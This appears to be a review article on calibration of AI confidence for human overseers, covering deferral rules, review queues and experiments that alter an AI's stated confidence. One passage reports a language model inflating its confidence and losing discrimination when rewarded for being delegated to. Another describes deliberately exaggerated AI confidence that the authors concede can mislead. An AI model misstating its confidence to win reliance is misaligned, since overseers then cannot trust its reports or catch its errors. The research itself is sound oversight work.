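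The same pattern appears in medical prediction, where having the disease corresponds to a right answer and treating the patient corresponds to accepting it. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) compares treating the patients a model flags with treating everyone and treating no one. A model that overestimates risk tends to do worse than treating no one when the treatment threshold is above the frequency of the disease, and a model that underestimates risk tends to do worse than treating everyone when the threshold is below that frequency.

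A model that only ever understates its confidence can't leave the overseer worse off than having no model, because every answer that clears the threshold is reliable enough to accept. An overconfident model can, as S does with −200 against −150 for no model. But underconfidence isn't a safe choice when stakes are high. When the penalty for a mistake rose from 4 to 19, the loss from underconfidence more than doubled, from 42.5 to 95, because the overseer makes more mistakes than S on the easier half.

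W's lead over the overconfident S also depends on the penalty for a mistake. With a penalty of 19, a model whose answers the overseer always accepts would need an accuracy of 91.25% to match W, which is higher than the overseer's own accuracy. With a penalty of only 1, the overconfident S scores 70 to W's 60, because even its answers on the harder half are then worth accepting. The two models score the same when the penalty is about 2.3.

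### The tests on six datasets

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with small classifiers rather than language models. They used two synthetic datasets, Moons (two interlocking crescents) and Scenario1 (built to illustrate their argument), and four real ones covering German credit applications, credit risk data from the company FICO, reoffending, and deaths in hospital. They trained each classifier once in the usual way and once to maximise the team's utility. A mistake subtracted 1 from that utility, solving a case subtracted 0.5, and the overseer was always right when solving. The threshold for accepting an answer was therefore 75%, and an overseer working alone would get a utility of 0.5 per case.

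They measured utility in two ways. Realised utility is the average payoff, using the payoff table above. Expected utility replaces the actual result of each accepted answer with a value calculated from the classifier's output probabilities. The table gives the results for their linear classifiers, averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Accuracy with usual training | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in realised utility |
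|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Hospital deaths | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Moons | 0.885 | −0.020 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Scenario1 | 0.858 | −0.165 | +0.102 | +0.061 |

They repeated the test with small neural networks. Across both kinds of classifier, expected utility rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, but realised utility fell on all four real datasets with both kinds. Scenario1 was the only dataset where realised utility rose with both.

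The neural network on Scenario1 is the clearest example of a less accurate model being more useful to its overseer. With the usual training, its accuracy was 1 but its realised utility was 0.854. An accepted right answer is worth 1 and a case the overseer solves is worth 0.5, so the overseer must have been needlessly solving about 29% of the cases because the network's confidence on them was below 75%. Training for utility lowered the network's accuracy to 0.9 but raised its realised utility to 0.911. Raising the first network's stated confidence would have been better still, because the overseer would then have accepted all its answers, for a utility of 1.

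On the FICO data, by contrast, the retrained classifier had low confidence in every case, so its overseer solved them all and earned 0.5, the same as working alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that the original classifier's expected utility was lower, at 0.487, and take this as a sign that some models shouldn't be deployed. But its realised utility was 0.575, so an overseer would have done better with it than alone, and retraining removed that benefit. The reoffending classifiers' utility also fell, from 0.52 to 0.5.

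Bansal and colleagues suspected that the training procedure was getting stuck, so they cut each dataset down to its two most informative features and searched the possible linear classifiers exhaustively, which can't get stuck. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but realised utility still fell on five. When they searched for the highest realised utility instead, the gains on new data were 0.068 on Scenario1 and 0.034 on Moons, but at most 0.007 on any real dataset, and two real datasets showed small losses. The tests therefore show that the most accurate model can be the wrong choice, but not that choosing it loses much utility on real data.

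### Why the training objective rewards exaggeration

Bansal and colleagues put the gap down to a known problem, that improving one measure of a classifier often fails to improve another. There is a more specific reason in the formula for expected utility. For an accepted answer it is:

(1 + β) × (probability the model gave to the true answer) − β

They write that this measure "incentivizes systems that output a calibrated belief", but it does the reverse. Take a yes-or-no question on which the model's answer has a chance p of being right, and let q be the confidence it states. If q is above the threshold, the average score is:

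(1 + β) × [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − β

This is a straight line in q with a slope of (1 + β)(2p − 1), which is positive whenever p is above one half. In that case, stating 100% gives the best score even when p is lower, so the measure is not a proper scoring rule.

This measure gives W 26.25 for the 100 cases when each mistake carries a penalty of 4. If W stated 100% confidence on the easier half instead of 95%, the figure would be 37.5. The overseer would accept the same answers and earn 37.5 either way.

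The fault is well known in the theory of scoring. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that paying forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome is improper. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives a small example of the same rule, written as a penalty equal to the absolute gap between forecast and outcome. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.47 for reporting 65%.

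The same formula probably explains what happened on the FICO and reoffending data. In those tests, an answer with a well-calibrated 80% confidence is worth 0.6 if the overseer accepts it, which is more than the 0.5 from the overseer solving the case. Under the measure, it scores only 0.36. Every well-calibrated answer between 75% and about 85% scores below 0.5, so handing the case back appears better than having the answer accepted. A classifier's score can therefore rise if such answers move up towards 100% or down below the threshold. On Scenario1 and the hospital data, the retrained classifiers did make more high-confidence predictions than the originals. On FICO, all the predictions ended up below the threshold.

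Realised utility doesn't have this fault, because it is the payoff from acting on a forecast, and such payoffs are always proper scores. (*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) has a one-line proof.) But when the threshold is 80%, it scores forecasts of 81% and 100% the same, so it doesn't reward calibration within the range that the overseer accepts. A model trained for this overseer could give very poor advice to another whose threshold is 95%.

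### What changes when the assumptions fail

The model assumes that overseers always choose the option with the higher payoff, take the stated confidence at face value, are equally good at every case, and have no limit on their time.

#### Overseers who don't always choose the better option

Bansal and colleagues suggest relaxing the first assumption by letting the overseer accept an answer above the threshold only some of the time. If the chance of accepting is the same for every such answer, the model's gain or loss relative to working alone shrinks in proportion. An overseer who accepts half of these answers would still earn more with W (18.75) than with the overconfident S (12.5).

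The ranking can change if reliance depends on the model's record. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, call the rationality assumption strong and replace it with trust. Their simulated people follow their own judgement when they are confident. Otherwise, they take the AI's answer with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases where they are confident. On pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects, people working alone were right 65.1% of the time. With a standard AI that was 69.9% accurate, the team was right 69.1% of the time. An AI trained on this model of behaviour was only 65.0% accurate, but it raised the team's accuracy to 70.9%.

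Its advantage came from being right where people were unsure without losing their trust elsewhere. Calibration played no part, because the simulated people never saw the AI's confidence. A pair of specialist models with a rule for switching between them did better still, at 75.1%, and was also the most accurate system in the test.

#### Overseers who don't take the number at face value

An overseer who has learned that S's "95%" means 73% will solve those cases and earn 42.5. For this overseer S's miscalibration is harmless, and S is simply the better model. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, analyse overseers of this kind, who know how accurate the AI really is at each level of confidence. In their model solving costs no effort and every mistake costs the same. If h is the overseer's accuracy and A is the AI's, the share of right final answers is:

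h × [A × Φ(r) + (1 − A) × Φ(r + d)] + A × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit h − logit A)/d − d/2

Here d is the distance between the AI's average confidence on right answers and its average confidence on wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit x is ln(x/(1 − x)). The first term covers cases where the overseer keeps their own answer, and the second counts the right answers they accept from the AI.

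The formula depends on discrimination, through d, but not on calibration. If the overseer is right 70% of the time, an AI with 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.6 leads to about 76% right answers, while one with 65% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9 leads to about 82%. A weaker AI can never lead to more right answers in this way if the overseer is only guessing, because the best policy is then to accept everything. Li and Steyvers also found that a weaker AI could lead to better results in an experiment with 110 people.

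Many overseers are in between. They suspect that the stated confidence is off, but not in which direction. Rothblum and Yona work out the threshold that keeps the worst possible loss as small as it can be when any stated figure may be wrong by up to α. Thresholds in the middle of the range stay as they are. A threshold t between 1 − α and 1 − α/2 moves up to 2t − (1 − α), and above that range the overseer should accept nothing. (Very low thresholds move down in the same way.)

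S's largest error is 22 percentage points. If an overseer allows for an error that large and each mistake loses 19, the threshold rises from 87.5% to 97%. They accept S's answers at 99%, solve the problems at 95% themselves, and end with −55, the same as if they had recalibrated S. But if they have no reason to believe W is well calibrated and are equally suspicious of it, they reject its answers at 95% too. They then end with −150 instead of −75 and get no benefit from W's calibration.

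In tests on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, Rothblum and Yona found that the cautious threshold helped when the model had learned from few cases. It did harm when the model had learned from plenty of data and they allowed for more miscalibration than the model actually had.

Overseers may also give too little weight to the confidence a model reports, in which case calibrated confidence isn't necessarily the most useful. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that exaggerating an AI's confidence could improve people's final answers.

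#### Overseers who run out of time

W's overseer solves 50 cases, while the overconfident S's overseer solves none. If W's overseer has time to solve only 20, they have to accept 30 answers from the harder half, each worth −0.75, and W's total drops from 37.5 to 15. The overconfident S's total stays at 25. W's total is higher only if its overseer can solve at least 34 of the 100 cases.

#### Overseers who are better at some cases than others

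If cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the overseer, W can lose its lead. Suppose a mistake subtracts 4 and the overseer is right on 98% of the easier half and 82% of the harder half, which is still 90% overall. The threshold for accepting an answer is now 88% on the easier half and 72% on the harder half. The overseer still accepts W's answers on the easier half and solves the rest, but each solved case is now worth −0.4, so W's total falls to 17.5. The total for the overconfident S stays at 25. Accepting S's answers on the harder half is now the right choice, because 73% of them are right, which is above the 72% threshold.

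If the overseer's accuracy is reversed, to 82% on the easier half and 98% on the harder half, the payoff is 57.5 with W and still 25 with the overconfident S. So a calibrated weak model is most valuable to an overseer who is good at the cases the model is unsure about.

These totals assume that overseers know how good they are at each kind of case, and that their judgement adds nothing else to the model's number. If they have information that the model lacks, calibration may not be enough. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that in some situations, even when a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, no overseer who trusts it more when it is higher can make the best decisions. Calibration holds only on average, so the model's confidence can still be misleading among cases where the overseer has a particular level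 of confidence.

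## Deferral rules, and overseers who know what the model does not

So far the overseer has looked at every answer and decided whether to accept it. When there are too many answers for that, software can decide which ones to accept and pass the rest to the overseer. Online platforms moderate content this way, with a model removing obviously prohibited posts and people judging the ambiguous ones. The overseer never sees the answers the software accepts, so they can't notice when a stated 95% confidence looks wrong.

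### Two rules for handing over a case

The older rule goes back to Chow's work in 1970 on when a classifier should reject a case instead of guessing. Let e be the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of handing over a case. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, keeping it costs (1 − p)e on average. Handing the case over is better when that exceeds c:

Hand over if p < 1 − c/e

If a mistake is five times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 80%. The accept-or-check threshold follows the same rule, with c including both the overseer's effort and expected mistakes.

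Chow's rule treats c as the same for every case, but an overseer may be very good at some cases and poor at others. Learning to defer, a line of research that began around 2018, estimates the overseer's chance of being right on each case as well as the model's. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the simplest version, which they credit to Mozannar and Sontag. For a case with features x:

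Hand over if P(overseer is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

The two rules disagree about one of these three invented cases from an accounts office:

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Overseer's chance | Chow's rule, 80% threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 95% | 90% | Model | Model |
| Lease | 70% | 90% | Overseer | Overseer |
| Foreign tax question | 60% | 50% | Overseer | Model |

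Chow's rule sends the tax question to the overseer because the model's confidence is low, although the overseer is even less likely to get it right. On average, Chow's rule gives 2.35 right answers out of 3, and learning to defer gives 2.45.

Learning to defer can also include a fee for the overseer's time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that each case goes to whoever has the lowest expected loss, fee included. If the fee is a quarter of the loss from a mistake, the lease stays with the model too, because the model's expected loss is 0.30 of a mistake and the overseer's is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35.

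### A fixed share of cases, or a fixed threshold

Both rules compare the model's confidence with another number, so they go wrong if the confidence is on the wrong side of that number. A system can avoid the comparison by giving the overseer a fixed share of the cases, starting with those where the model is least confident.

Models W and S from the worked example show how much this matters. Of the 100 cases, W is right on 95% of the easier half and 65% of the harder half. S is right on 97% and 73%. The overseer is right on 90% of each half. The table gives the average number of correct final answers.

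| Model | Stated confidence | Overseer gets the 50 least confident cases | Overseer gets every case below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 95% and 65% | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| S, overconfident | 99% and 95% | 93.5 | 85 |
| S, underconfident | 78% and 55% | 93.5 | 90 |

With a fixed share, S is the better model whatever confidence it states, because it is still less confident on the harder half. With a fixed threshold, W is better than either version of S because, as before, the overconfident S defers nothing to the overseer and the underconfident S defers everything. Learning to defer gives the same results as the threshold here if it takes the stated confidence at face value, since no stated figure falls between 80% and the overseer's 90%.

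Ranking cases by the model's doubt is enough only if the overseer is about equally good at all of them. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that when a system may consult a person on only a limited share of cases, it should choose those where consulting reduces the expected loss most. If the accounts office can hand over only one case, it should hand over the lease, where the overseer is 20 percentage points better than the model. The model is less sure about the tax question, but handing that over would make the expected result worse.

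Choosing by the size of the gap brings back some of the need for calibration. Suppose the model states 99%, 98% and 55% for the three cases. It still ranks its own answers correctly, but the tax question now looks like the best one to hand over, because the overseer appears to be only 5 points worse there and 8 points worse on the lease. (Pugnana and colleagues treat the share as a maximum, so with these figures their rule would hand over nothing.)

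### What the deciding component has to know

When either the model or the overseer answers each case alone, the answer is as well calibrated as whoever gave it. Nalisnick and colleagues show that calibration is then needed in the rejector, the component that decides who answers. The rejector has to estimate the overseer's chance of being right and compare it with the model's confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues also prove that a calibrated rejector makes the best possible choices only if it sorts cases finely enough to separate those the overseer should take from the rest.

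Deciding when to defer gets harder as the overseer's expertise becomes more specific. The rejector only needs to recognise fractures if a radiologist is better than the model at all of them, but it has to recognise hairline wrist fractures in children if the radiologist is better only at those. If the expertise is specific enough, the rejector would need so much of the overseer's knowledge that there would be little reason to consult them. Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the rejector the model's output as well as the case itself, which most existing systems don't do.

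Perfect calibration is not enough when the overseer uses information that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model is right on 80% of one kind of insurance claim, and the overseer can phone the claimant. Half the time the call settles the matter, and the overseer is right 98% of the time. The other half, nobody answers, and the overseer is right 50% of the time. The overseer's average is 74%, so the model keeps all the claims and gets 80% right. If it could predict which calls would succeed, it could hand over just those claims and raise overall accuracy to 89%. Both of its estimates, 80% and 74%, are correct, but it still loses 9 points of accuracy. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this kind of loss disappears only if the overseer's chance of being right stays on the same side of the model's confidence whatever the hidden information is.

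In such cases it may be a mistake to give the whole decision to one party. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task with four possible answers that depend on two yes-or-no facts. The model sees one fact and the overseer sees the other, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. Someone with both facts would always be right. As a real example, they cite doctors who consider a patient's use of blood thinners when assessing stomach and bowel bleeding, although the standard nine-item score leaves it out.

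Better calibration doesn't always improve a combined answer either. Nalisnick and colleagues combined an image classifier's probabilities with labels from 145 people and varied how well calibrated the classifier was. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined results. The people and the classifier saw the same pictures, so the combining formula, which assumes that their errors are independent, in effect counted shared evidence twice. In a second test, on skin lesions, the classifier saw only the image, and a simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. This time the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combined results. These experiments tested the results about combining answers, but the results about the rejector rest mainly on proofs.

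### Calibrating to the overseer's own confidence

The alternative is to let the overseer make every decision and show them the model's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that even perfect calibration can then fail an overseer who has private information. The table adds figures to an example from their proof, in which a doctor and an AI each judge whether a patient will benefit from a treatment. Each cell gives the share of patients who benefit, and the six filled cells cover equal numbers of patients.

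| Doctor's own confidence | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Middle | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For instance, the patients it puts at 40% fall into three cells with benefit rates of 20%, 20% and 80%, which average 40%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 20%, 50% and 60% of patients benefit at its three levels. Suppose treating is right when the chance of benefit is above 50%. The best policy is then to treat only the patients in the three 80% cells, and it is right 80% of the time.

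A sensible doctor won't find that policy. At an AI confidence of 50%, the policy requires treating patients when the doctor is moderately confident but not when the doctor is highly confident. Any doctor who treats more readily when either confidence is higher gets at least one cell wrong and is right at most 70% of the time. That maximum is still higher than the 60% that the doctor or the AI would achieve alone.

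The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately at each level of the doctor's confidence. In this example, it would show 20% or 80% in every cell, and the doctor could simply follow it. The doctor has to state their confidence before seeing the AI's, and each level needs its own set of past cases with known outcomes.

The doctor needs a property that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human-alignment, which means that the chance of a positive outcome never falls when both the person's and the AI's confidence rise. In existing data on four tasks, people with AI advice did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities from photographs, the task with the best alignment. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the reason.

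Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez followed it with an experiment in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), in which 703 people played a card game with AI advice. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could change the guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. When a player's first guess was wrong, players in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess.

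The remedy itself, recalibrating the AI's confidence to match the players' own, achieved much less. A fourth group saw the same cards as the worst-aligned group, but with the AI's confidence recalibrated using data from 302 other players. This raised the rate of best guesses by about 2 percentage points. The 15-point difference came from changing what the people saw, which a developer usually can't do.

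Alignment may also make it easier for overseers to learn from experience. If an overseer has 4 levels of confidence and an AI states 12 different confidence figures, there are 48 combinations, and without alignment each might need its own decision. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that with perfect alignment the overseer needs only one threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of their own, or 4 in all. Over T cases, the total loss from learning grows at least as fast as √(48T) in the hardest unaligned problems. With alignment, a simple procedure can keep this loss on the order of √(4T log T), however many figures the AI uses. Both results assume that the overseer eventually learns the right answer to every case.

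### What calibration alone can't guarantee

Following whichever of two calibrated parties is more confident can be less accurate than following either one alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a more general result in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider any fixed rule that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, and call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, which is a low bar. They show that every reliable rule follows the same party on every case, except possibly when another party is completely certain.

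The reason is that calibration describes each party separately and leaves open who is right when they disagree. Suppose an overseer and a model each give a probability of "yes" for 100 cases:

| Cases | Overseer | Model | Actual "yes" in world 1 | Actual "yes" in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | 45 | 40 |
| 5 | 90% | 20% | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 20% | 90% | 0 | 5 |
| 45 | 20% | 20% | 10 | 5 |

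In both worlds, both parties are perfectly calibrated, and each alone is right 85 times in 100. Following the more confident party and averaging the two probabilities both mean saying "yes" whenever the parties disagree. That gets 80 in 100 right in world 1 and 90 in world 2. Saying "no" whenever they disagree reverses those scores. The stated probabilities are identical in the two worlds, so they can't be used to tell which rule is better.

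The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that simple rules usually fail, and averaging works well in many settings. Peng and colleagues name two ways around the theorem. One is for the parties' errors to be independent, which is hard to ensure with a person and a model. The other is to have data on how the parties behave together, such as a record of past disagreements and who was right. In the example, a handful of resolved disagreements would be enough to distinguish the worlds. Learning to defer differs from simply following the more confident party because it relies on this kind of data.

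The exception for certainty suggests a division of work in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. The second party has to be certain, because even 95% confidence that is calibrated overall may be far off in the cases where the first party disagrees.

### When the experts are busy

Most work on learning to defer assigns a fixed penalty to each case the model hands to an expert. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object that a team of experts can handle only so many cases an hour, so each case in the queue delays the ones behind it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) had already added a human review queue to the theory, with separate losses for wrong classifications, delays and posts that nobody reviews.

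The delay grows very quickly as the experts approach full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for cases that arrive at random:

Average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average time per case

Here ρ is the share of the experts' capacity in use, and v measures how much the time per case varies. If an overseer needs 6 minutes per case on average, v is 1, and 8 cases arrive each hour, then ρ is 0.8 and the average wait is 24 minutes. One needless handover an hour raises ρ to 0.9 and more than doubles the average wait, to 54 minutes.

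The overseer's limited capacity adds to the harm from underconfidence. If the overseer can review 10 cases an hour and the threshold is 80%, W hands over 8 of the 16 cases it handles each hour, which the overseer can manage. The underconfident S hands over all 16, so the queue grows by 6 cases every hour. An overconfident model causes no queue, but the overseer doesn't see its errors.

False alarms in medical triage have a similar effect. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models an AI that moves scans with a suspected blocked brain artery to the front of the queue. This delays patients with a different emergency, bleeding around the brain. Their average extra wait is less than about 15 minutes at one setting, but rises to about 50 minutes as the AI raises more false alarms.

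The best threshold therefore depends on the backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives a version of Chow's rule for a language model with a queue of experts, who are assumed always to be right:

Hand over if p < 1 − M(b)/e

M(b) is the loss from one more handover when b cases are already waiting, including the expected delay to later cases. If a mistake carries a loss of 10 and M rises from 1 to 3 as the queue fills, the confidence threshold for handing over a case falls from 90% to 70%. This system needs the model's confidence to be well calibrated throughout that range, whereas a system with a fixed threshold needs this only near that threshold.

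Wang and Rachev prove that the system should also hand over more cases when the model becomes less reliable, because the same stated confidence then means more errors. The experts therefore get the most work when the model is least reliable, and beyond some point no threshold can maintain safety without the queue growing without limit. The experts' work may suffer too. Bartolucci and Vivo find that busy reviewers do best to check fewer AI outputs and spend less time even on risky ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the overseer's accuracy change with the number of cases they have already handled, and keeps their workload between set limits.

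A system that learns its model's reliability while in use has another reason to hand over cases, because it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. Reviews will correct an initial estimate of reliability that is too low, but if the estimate is too high at some level of confidence, the system stops handing over those cases and may never get the feedback needed to correct it. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* therefore uses a pessimistic estimate for any level of confidence with few reviewed answers, while still taking into account the longer queue that more reviews would create.

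## Experiments that change an AI's stated confidence

The overseers in the worked examples either take a stated confidence at face value or know exactly how to correct it. Researchers have tested what real people do by changing an AI's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy the same. The results depend heavily on whether people find out which answers were right and on how good they are at the task themselves.

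### The same accuracy with higher or lower confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person chose a city, saw an AI's choice and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was a script that got 70% of the photos right for everyone. Its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. People practised on 10 photos and then did 30 more, without ever learning which answers were right. People working without the AI got 65.1% of these photos right.

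| AI's average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 17% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 27% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 27% | 41% | 7.2 points |

(The two middle columns are shares of all the photos the AI got right or wrong, apparently including those where the person had already chosen the same city.)

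Overconfidence led people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers but no more of its right ones. Underconfidence led them to accept far fewer right answers, and about as many wrong ones as the calibrated group did. Either fault removed about 40 to 45% of the benefit of having the AI, or roughly one and a half photos out of 30.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate a miscalibrated AI would have to be to help people as much as the calibrated one did. Suppose people kept switching at the same rates, and the photos that the AI got wrong were no harder for people than the others. Each extra percentage point of AI accuracy would then add about 0.65 points to people's final accuracy if the AI stated 80% on average, but only about 0.34 points if it stated 60%. To match the calibrated AI, the AI that stated 80% would have to be right about 77% of the time, and it would then hardly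 be overconfident. The AI that stated 60% would have to be right about 86% of the time, because people who seldom take an AI's answers gain little when those answers improve.

Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought the confidence was about right, and the groups reported similar levels of trust. People who get no feedback therefore seem to take the AI's stated confidence at face value.

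In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave the right answer after each practice photo and the AI's overall score after the practice. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their results were no better. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the overconfident AI, 7.0 with the underconfident one and 12.5 with the calibrated one.

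People who knew that their AI was overconfident switched to fewer of its wrong answers (32%, down from 41%), but also to fewer of its right ones (20%, down from 27%). Their trust in its predictions was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the AI was equally accurate in both. They seem to have discounted its answers when only its stated confidence was wrong. People who knew that their AI was underconfident had good reason to use it more, but they did not switch to its answers significantly more often. The warnings may have contributed to these results. Their example of overconfidence was an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

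Li and colleagues matched confidence to accuracy only on average. The AI's stated confidence on each photo varied by up to 15 points around the group's average, so even the calibrated AI wasn't necessarily right 80% of the time when it stated 80%. Mistakes in the task were also harmless, and people may be more cautious when mistakes have consequences.

### When exaggerated confidence helps

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people did better when a roughly calibrated AI overstated its confidence. Participants answered 32 two-option questions on one of four subjects: the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's mark on the same scale, and could then move their own. The "AI" advice was really the average response of earlier participants. People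 knew the advice was about 80% accurate, but got no feedback on individual questions.

In the first round of data, people often left their mark where it was. They moved it on 35% of the sarcasm questions and 56% of the city questions, with the other two subjects in between. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much. They then used the model to find the confidence figures that should lead to the best final answers, using this formula:

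New confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

Here |A| is the AI's original confidence as log-odds. An α above 1 scales up the confidence, and β sets a minimum. With β = 1, for example, the AI never states a confidence below 73%. The formula keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't affect discrimination.

New participants, 50 for each subject, saw either the AI's original confidence or an exaggerated one. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all subjects, with larger gains on paintings and cities. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities.

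Exaggeration helped because the advice was more accurate than the people using it. When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two options, one of them must be right. The last column below shows how often the AI would be right if their mistakes were independent. For the three-way photo task used by Li and colleagues, it counts only the photos where exactly one of them was right.

| Task | People alone | AI | AI is the one that is right |
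|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 57% |
| Cities (Li and colleagues) | 65.1% | 70% | 56% |

(The first four figures were probably higher in reality. The advice came from earlier participants, who tend to make the same mistakes as later ones, and shared mistakes don't cause disagreements.)

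In the painting task, anything that makes people switch more often will help, even if it gives them no information about which answers to doubt. In the task used by Li and colleagues, an extra switch chosen at random is barely better than a coin toss. People in that task gained most from knowing when to switch, and exaggerating the AI's confidence couldn't help them with that.

Overstated confidence also helps only if people would otherwise under-use the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe an imaginary person who follows the AI only if its confidence is more than 10 points above their own, and who is right 64% of the time when 80% sure. If the AI states a calibrated 85%, this person ignores it and stays at 64% accuracy. If it states 91% for the same answer, the person follows it and is right 85% of the time. For someone who follows advice too readily, understating the AI's confidence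 can help most.

Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use and accept that the altered figures can mislead people. They did not test experts, and they assumed that people's reactions to the AI would stay the same. An overseer who discovered the exaggeration might also distrust the answers, as people did in the second city experiment. The altered figures would also be unsafe for an overseer who uses a confidence threshold, because more wrong answers would pass it.

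A language model may not exaggerate its confidence in a consistent way. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tested a model on multiple-choice mathematics questions, first by asking for its confidence directly and then in a game that rewarded it when a user delegated to it. When asked directly, the model stated 82% confidence on average and was right 73% of the time. In the game, its overconfidence rose from about 10 percentage points to 19, and the difference between its average confidence on right and wrong answers fell from 0.29 to 0.14. Of the answers to which it gave at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game but only 74% within it. An overseer could correct for a fixed exaggeration, but no correction would restore the lost information about which answers were more likely to be right.

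### Learning to correct a miscalibrated AI

Feedback can teach people to make the correction themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people play 50 rounds of a game with coloured dots. In each round, people watched the dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time in every group.

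| AI's confidence | Best rule | People's accuracy, rounds 1–10 | People's accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the early rounds and 19% in the last ten. Like the overseer who learns that a stated 95% means 73%, they were no longer harmed by the miscalibration.

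Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation for how accurate a person believes the AI to be:

Log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The number b represents a person's general trust in the AI, and w represents how much attention they pay to its stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. People began with an average b of 0.6, so they treated a stated 50% as about 65%. With the overconfident AI, b fell to −1.9, and with the underconfident one it rose to 2.5. In both groups, w rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3. Based on these averages, people at first expected the overconfident AI to be right whenever it stated more than about 23%. By the end they required about 66%, most of the way to the best cut-off of 75%.

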